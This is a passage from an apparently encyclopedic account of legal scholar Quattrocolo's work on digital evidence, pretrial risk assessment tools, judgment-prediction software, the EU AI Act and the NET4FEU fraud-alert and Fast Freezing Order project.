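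The missing message raises a question of completeness, which is harder to answer. Anglano (2014), in *Forensic Analysis of WhatsApp Messenger on Android Smartphones*, showed that an analyst can combine the traces the app leaves on a phone to reconstruct the order of messages and recover deleted contacts. The expert could look for traces of the missing message in a similar way and extract the phone's data again with a different program. The expert could also put known messages on a test phone and check whether the first program finds them all. If it misses some, the defence has a concrete objection. If these checks find nothing, the message may never have existed, or the phone may have kept no trace of it.

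Files on a phone change constantly, so a second extraction made minutes after the first can differ from it without any tampering, and the expert has to compare the messages themselves. Technical methods also can't determine who pays the expert or whether the judge must allow a second extraction. The claim that the solutions are *mainly* technical is therefore too strong, even though lawyers can't do without technical solutions.

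The three computer scientists also built a tool that automates the study of Android apps. In *The Android Forensics Automator (AnForA)* (2020), they tested it on apps that other researchers had already analysed, to compare the results, and assessed its repeatability, among other properties. Quattrocolo was still publishing with the group in 2022. The *Global Jurist* paper has five citations in Scopus, according to the university's record.

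### Recent rulings, the AI Act and deepfakes

Courts have since had to decide how much access the defence needs. In February 2024 the Court of Cassation ruled on encrypted messages that the French authorities had obtained and decrypted. It held that a defendant's lack of access to the algorithm does not in itself violate fundamental rights. The court reasoned that a wrong key cannot decrypt even part of a message, so there is no reason to suspect altered text unless the defence points to something specific. This is a good reason to trust the text of each decrypted message, but it does not show that the record is complete, because other messages from the same conversation may be missing.

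The European Court of Human Rights had given Quattrocolo's argument more support in *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023). Turkish courts had convicted a teacher of belonging to a terrorist organisation, relying decisively on data showing he had used an encrypted messaging app called ByLock. They did not give him the raw data or respond to his request for an independent examination of it. The Grand Chamber left the admissibility of the data to Turkish law but found the trial unfair because, without the data or a response from the judges, he had not had a genuine opportunity to challenge the evidence. Its finding did not rest on a lack of access to source code.

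In April 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on data about users of EncroChat, an encrypted phone service that French police had infiltrated. German prosecutors had obtained the data from France. The court held that judges must disregard such evidence if the defendant cannot comment on it effectively and it is likely to have a decisive influence on the findings of fact. This gives the defence the exclusion rule that the European Court of Human Rights has declined to create, but only for evidence obtained through this form of EU cooperation.

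Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, AI systems that police and prosecutors use to evaluate the reliability of evidence are high-risk, and their developers must state the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. In her slides for *#Digitalisation and #ArtificialIntelligence in Criminal Justice*, a 2025 ERA training seminar in Prague, Quattrocolo objects that the Act's compliance system takes too little account of the differences between fields. She would have preferred a directive with general goals, followed by separate technical regulations for areas such as medicine and law enforcement.

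A month earlier she was due to speak in Florence on automatically generated evidence, digital opacity and deepfakes, according to the Università di Firenze's *Dialoghi per una riscrittura del processo penale* (2025). The programme gives only the title of her talk, not her argument. Deepfakes, which are synthetic images or recordings that pass as real, complicate her earlier account. A court that receives a refrigerator's log knows that software produced it, but with a suspected deepfake that is the fact in dispute, and the defendant may be the one who needs to prove it.

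## Predicting crime: her arguments and her European projects

Besides records of the past, such as phone messages and refrigerator logs, Quattrocolo has written about software that makes predictions. In criminal justice, a program may estimate whether a person will commit a crime or flee before trial. It may estimate how a court will rule by comparing a case with earlier ones. It may also pick out a bank transfer that is probably part of a fraud, which is closer to detection than to forecasting because the transfer is already under way. Quattrocolo discussed predictions about defendants and courts in the last part of her 2020 book and in several articles. Her European project NET4FEU, which began in 2024, deals with suspicious transfers.

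### Forecasting what a defendant will do

Courts normally decide what someone has done. A judge deciding whether to detain a suspect before trial must also consider what the suspect might do next, usually with little information and little guidance from the law. In *Forecasting the future while investigating the past* (2021), Quattrocolo compares legal presumptions and risk assessment tools as aids to that decision. The tools estimate how likely a person is to offend or, in some cases, to miss a court date.

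Italy's 1988 code of criminal procedure contained no presumptions about detention, but a 1991 reform introduced a double presumption for a list of organised crimes. Once there was enough evidence against a suspect, judges had to presume that release would be dangerous and that only custody could contain the danger. The suspect could try to rebut the first presumption but not the second. One aim was to protect judges from retaliation by taking the decision away from them. In 2009 the list grew to include crimes unconnected with criminal organisations. From 2010 the Constitutional Court cut back the second presumption, which remains irrebuttable for sedition, terrorism and mafia membership.

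Quattrocolo dislikes both kinds of presumption. When suspects are allowed to rebut it, they have to do the work that the authorities should do, and when no rebuttal is allowed, their own circumstances no longer matter. The United States has had similar presumptions in federal cases since 1984, and the share of federal defendants in pre-trial detention rose from 53 per cent in 2000 to 59 per cent in 2016.

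Risk assessment tools replace the assumption with a calculation. When she wrote, 28 American jurisdictions were using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses nine factors from a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, and doesn't require an interview. Its designers drew on about 750,000 cases and left out race, ethnicity and geography. The PSA gives separate scores for the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. The federal courts have their own tool, the PTRA, which also uses employment, education, housing and citizenship.

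Suppose a judge must decide whether to detain a man of 30 accused of theft. He has an earlier conviction and missed a court date last year, and both count against him on the PSA's failure-to-appear scale. They place him in a group in which, if the tool is accurate, about 20 per cent will miss their hearing, but the score cannot show whether he will be one of them. Perhaps he was in hospital on the day of the missed hearing, and now lives near the court with a young daughter. None of the nine factors covers these facts. Italian law requires a concrete and present danger that this particular suspect will flee, and a 20 per cent rate in a group cannot prove that by itself.

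Forensic scientists call this the "group to individual" problem. A judge who thinks that unemployed people tend to abscond is also reasoning from a group, without having counted how many do. The tool at least makes the generalisation visible, so that others can test it, but it cannot decide how much risk justifies detention. *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness*, by the human rights data analysis group HRDAG, points out that the same 20 per cent might lead to detention in one place and not in another, depending on how much risk the jurisdiction tolerates.

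There is a good case for the tools. Human decisions about bail are inconsistent. Economists whose work Quattrocolo cites estimated in a simulation that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.8 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the jail population by up to 42 per cent without increasing crime. She also quotes a federal study that found the PTRA much better than the presumptions at identifying high-risk defendants, because the presumptions depend mainly on the charge.

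Results in real courts have been less impressive. In Kentucky, according to research she cites, releases rose when the state made risk assessment mandatory, but within two years more people were in custody than before. Koepke and Robinson argue in *Danger Ahead* that the scores may be wrong because developers train the tools on data from before recent bail reforms. The tools therefore overestimate the risk of people who are now more likely to come to court because of those reforms. Quattrocolo also found no convincing independent research showing that the factors in the failure-to-appear scores predict flight.

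Her main objection to risk assessment tools in Italy rests on Article 220 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, which forbids expert reports on a defendant's character, personality or tendency to offend, except when a court is dealing with how to carry out a sentence. She argues that this rules out the tools before and during the trial. Her argument is persuasive for a score that estimates future crime, but it is less clear that the ban covers a failure-to-appear score based only on past convictions and missed hearings, since nobody has assessed the defendant's personality and the judge may already look at the same record.

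She softens her position at the end of the 2021 article. She still thinks that Article 220 excludes the tools, and she does not recommend the American ones for Italy, but the work had led her to think that judges need better information more than better legal formulas. Standards from outside the law might help them reach decisions better suited to each person and detain fewer people, provided the standards are accurate and validated and judges still give full reasons.

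Instead, she suggests that digital analysis could give the judge a fuller picture of the suspect, such as family ties that make flight unlikely. She does not think this would harm the presumption of innocence as long as detention is used to protect the proceedings from flight or tampering with evidence. She sees a greater threat in detention meant to prevent crime in general. Her suggestion carries a risk that she touches on only briefly, when she asks for reliable and neutral information. Software produces the suspect's digital profile, and the judge could see it before the defence has had a chance to correct it.

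In her 2022 essay for the research foundation ASTRID, Quattrocolo argues that no area of justice should be closed to new technology in advance, even where personal liberty is at stake. She would put risk assessment tools through the *Daubert* test, which the US Supreme Court set out in 1993 for scientific evidence. Under this test, courts consider factors such as whether other scientists have examined a method and how high its error rate is. She regards the debate over these tools as part of a dispute more than a century old about whether experts can identify dangerous people. The title of her 2019 article begins "New questions and old solutions?", and the last heading of the 2022 essay is "Old problems, new answers?"

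### Forecasting what a court will decide

Quattrocolo takes a firmer position against software that predicts judgments, at least as a substitute for a judge. In *Per un'intelligenza artificiale utile al giudizio penale* (2021), she distinguishes two designs. For an expert system, lawyers and programmers translate legal rules into code one at a time. Such a system can show every step that led to its result, but it is slow to build and needs changing whenever the law does. Case-based software searches large numbers of past judgments for patterns in what judges do, without modelling their reasons.

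She argues that the output of case-based software is not a decision. If courts convicted in 80 of 100 similar cases, that figure describes what those courts did. Someone still has to find out what happened in the new case and apply the law to it.

Deciding which cases are similar is also hard, because the software compares words and a criminal case has many variables. European supreme courts have often published only the legal principle they applied, without the facts, so the software has little to compare. The reasons in a judgment may also not be the real ones, because judges can reach a conclusion by intuition and justify it afterwards.

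Her strongest argument is about the authority of precedent. In Italy a judge is subject only to the law, and a lower court may depart from the usual interpretation, though a higher court can overturn its decision. Software trained on every first-instance judgment would treat the number of decisions as a measure of their quality, so an interpretation adopted by a hundred lower courts could outweigh a better one from the Court of Cassation. Developers could give the higher court more weight, but they would then be deciding how much authority each court has.

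Consistency is the best argument for these tools. Two people who did the same thing should not receive very different sentences because they had different judges, and a judge who saw how colleagues had dealt with similar cases might notice an outlier. Quattrocolo sees some use for predictions outside the courtroom, where they can help lawyers assess a client's risk. She is cautious even there, because the outcome of a case also depends on the evidence, the arguments and chance procedural events.

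She then makes a proposal of her own for petty cases. Italian judges can already convict someone of a minor offence on the prosecutor's file alone, by an order that the defendant may oppose. Quattrocolo asks whether software could produce such orders for a short list of offences that are easy to prove and that a court can punish with a fine:

1. The prosecutor investigates briefly, then files a charge and asks for a penalty.
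2. A hybrid of the two designs checks that each element of the offence is present and that no defence applies. It then works out the likeliest penalty from earlier cases.
3. The system issues a fine, reduced by a fixed fraction.
4. If the defendant opposes the order, it loses its effect and the case goes to a judge with full rights of defence. If not, the fine becomes final.

This would free judges for harder cases, but she admits that the order would not be a judicial decision unless a judge confirmed and signed it. She writes that judging must remain a human activity, partly because a trial is a ritual through which a community responds to a crime. The right to oppose an order is also useless to someone who never received it, a problem familiar from her work on absent defendants. Others might pay a wrong fine because opposing it would cost more.

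### What the rules now allow

In December 2018 the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice adopted the first European rules on the subject, a non-binding ethical charter on AI in judicial systems. Its principles are respect for fundamental rights, non-discrimination, secure and good-quality data, transparency, and control by the user. Judges must be able to check the data behind a result and must not be bound by the result. The charter encourages better search tools for case law but expresses "the most extreme reservations" about profiling individuals in criminal cases. Quattrocolo published an article on the charter the same year, and its title calls for an urgent discussion between criminal lawyers and computer scientists. She cites the charter for her point about the number and quality of decisions.

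Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding, prohibits AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. By its wording, the ban does not cover predictions of whether someone will flee. Nor does it cover software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective facts. The Act classes other tools that police use to estimate the risk of offending as high-risk, along with systems that help judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case. High-risk systems are lawful but must meet requirements such as those on data quality, documentation and human oversight. According to the Act's preamble, software may support a judge's decision but must not replace it. A simple points table like the PSA may not count as an AI system at all.

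The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Under the Act, the high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses like these, to December 2027 at the latest.

Italy's Law 132 of 23 September 2025 is stricter about who decides. Under Article 15, only the *magistrato*, a term that covers judges and prosecutors, may decide how to interpret and apply the law, how to assess facts and evidence, and whether to adopt measures. Quattrocolo's automated fine could not take effect under this rule without a judge, and signing an order without examining it would hardly satisfy the rule. The law does not expressly prohibit a judge from consulting a risk score, so her argument from Article 220 still matters in Italy.

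### Teaching and research projects

Quattrocolo's first two European projects as principal investigator were part of Jean Monnet, the EU programme that supports teaching and research on European integration. PreCrim (2020) was about preventing crime while respecting fundamental rights. EuDICRI, which began in 2022, is a teaching module on digital investigations and evidence in EU law. According to her English CV at the Università del Piemonte Orientale, she was Italy's national rapporteur on AI and criminal justice for the 2024 congress of the International Association of Penal Law. National rapporteurs describe their country's law so that a general rapporteur can compare systems. The Buenos Aires colloquium was part of the preparation for the congress.

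Next Generation UPP was a more practical project, in which universities and courts in north-west Italy worked together on the trial office that assists judges. Her English CV does not list it, so her part in it is unclear.

### NET4FEU: stopping the money before it disappears

NET4FEU deals with fraud against the EU budget. Since 2021 the European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO) has investigated and prosecuted such crimes through European Delegated Prosecutors, who work in the participating member states. It can ask for a freeze on a suspect's assets, but NET4FEU's *The Project* points out that the money may be gone before it can do so. Article 30 of the EPPO Regulation, which covers investigative measures, assumes that someone has already committed an offence and that an investigation has begun.

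This seems to happen often. Calavita (2026), in *Fast Freezing Orders for the EPPO*, puts the estimated damage in the EPPO's ongoing investigations at €67.27 billion. Courts and prosecutors had granted freezing orders for €1.13 billion, but the authorities had actually frozen only €288.93 million, about a quarter of the amount ordered and less than half a per cent of the damage. The comparison is rough, since not all damage corresponds to money in an account. Still, the gap between the amounts ordered and frozen fits Calavita's argument that orders come too late.

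*Every euro counts and so does every second*, an article on the EPPO's powers, notes that quick seizure is especially hard when a fraud involves several countries, and that the Regulation has no specific mechanism for cross-border freezing.

The team proposes an alert system followed by a very early freeze. For example, a company might receive an EU grant of €800,000 to buy machinery and, an hour later, send most of it to a new account abroad.

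1. Software analyses transactions in real time and picks out this one, perhaps because the speed and destination of the transfer match earlier frauds.
2. The system promptly reports the transfer to a European Delegated Prosecutor.
3. The prosecutor can block the money with a temporary freezing order, which the team calls a Fast Freezing Order, and then look into what the payment was for.

It might be a fraud, or the company might be paying a deposit to a foreign manufacturer.

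Legitimate payments far outnumber fraudulent ones, so even an accurate system would produce many false alarms. Suppose it screens a million payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. If it catches 90 of these and wrongly flags one legitimate payment in a thousand, it will send the prosecutors about 1,090 alerts, about 1,000 of them false. A prosecutor therefore has to check an alert before freezing anything, but checking gives real fraudsters more time.

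This design avoids some of Quattrocolo's objections to risk assessment tools because it looks for an event happening now and does not try to measure a person's character. The AI Act makes a similar distinction. Under its preamble, the ban on crime prediction does not extend to software that uses suspicious transactions to estimate the likelihood of fraud by companies. A system that built profiles of individual account holders would be harder to defend.

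NET4FEU's *People* lists five scholars of criminal procedure from Turin on the project team, including Quattrocolo, and two computer scientists, Luigi Di Caro and Amon Rapp. The outside experts include Eleonora Laurenza of the Bank of Italy and Emanuel Sallinger of the Vienna University of Technology. At an online seminar in February 2025, the team discussed new EU legal instruments with specialists from the Bank of Italy's financial intelligence unit, the bank Intesa Sanpaolo and the Guardia di Finanza, Italy's financial police, according to NET4FEU's *Effective Solutions to Prevent Assets Dispersion in PIF Crimes* (2025). ("PIF" comes from the French for the protection of financial interests.) Banks already monitor transactions for money laundering, so the team could learn from their practice.

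The final conference took place in Turin from 4 to 6 February 2026. In the programme, the University of Turin's *New European Tools for the Financial Interests of the EU* (2026), the alert system now appears to have a name, WarnPIF. Quattrocolo was scheduled to speak on recurrent patterns of fraud and, with Di Caro and Laurenza, on whether WarnPIF is feasible. The feasibility talk suggests that WarnPIF was still a design under study rather than a working system.

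The last morning was set aside for the team's proposal to amend the EPPO Regulation to introduce the new order. Andrea Venegoni, the Italian European Prosecutor, was to chair the session, and the speakers included Vânia Costa Ramos, chair of the European Criminal Bar Association, which represents defence lawyers. The proposal has no legal force because only the EU's institutions can change the Regulation, and the treaty requires a special legislative procedure for the EPPO's rules.

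The project planned six reports, including a comparison of national laws, a survey of software that detects financial crime, a study of the risks to fundamental rights, and recommendations for the new order. In January 2026 NET4FEU's *Results* page still marked all six "to be approved". Some of the team's work has since appeared as articles in Quattrocolo's journal, *La legislazione penale*.

### Contesting a freeze

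A company whose account is frozen by mistake may be unable to pay its staff. Calavita's article gives part of the team's answer. The order would be a short, strictly temporary "bridge" to the ordinary freezing procedures. Calavita classifies it as preventive in its immediate aim but also as a coercive act within criminal proceedings, which give the company stronger defence rights than an administrative measure would. Calavita finds real tension with the presumption of innocence, the right to information, access to a lawyer and the right to an effective remedy, but concludes that the model strikes a "defensible balance".

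The classification also creates a difficulty, because the team wants an order that prosecutors can use before an ordinary investigation is far enough along, but a coercive act in criminal proceedings requires proceedings to be open already. An alert would presumably have to be enough to open a case, even though most alerts could be false by the arithmetic above.

Cabiale (2026), another member of the team, considers in *Fast Freezing Order and Right to an Effective Remedy* what the main features of a remedy should be after a Delegated Prosecutor issues such an order. Designing one is difficult because a freeze of only a few days may end before a judge can hear the company, and a later ruling that the freeze was unjustified will not undo a missed payroll. A useful remedy would therefore need either a very fast hearing or compensation afterwards.

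The company in the example could defend itself without the source code by producing the contract for the machinery and the manufacturer's invoice, which would answer the suspicion whatever the software had calculated. To do that, it has to know which transfer caused the alert and why it looked suspicious. Prosecutors may be reluctant to explain, because fraudsters could use the explanation to avoid the next alert. But if the only reason given in the order is that the system found the payment suspicious, the company has to guess what to disprove.
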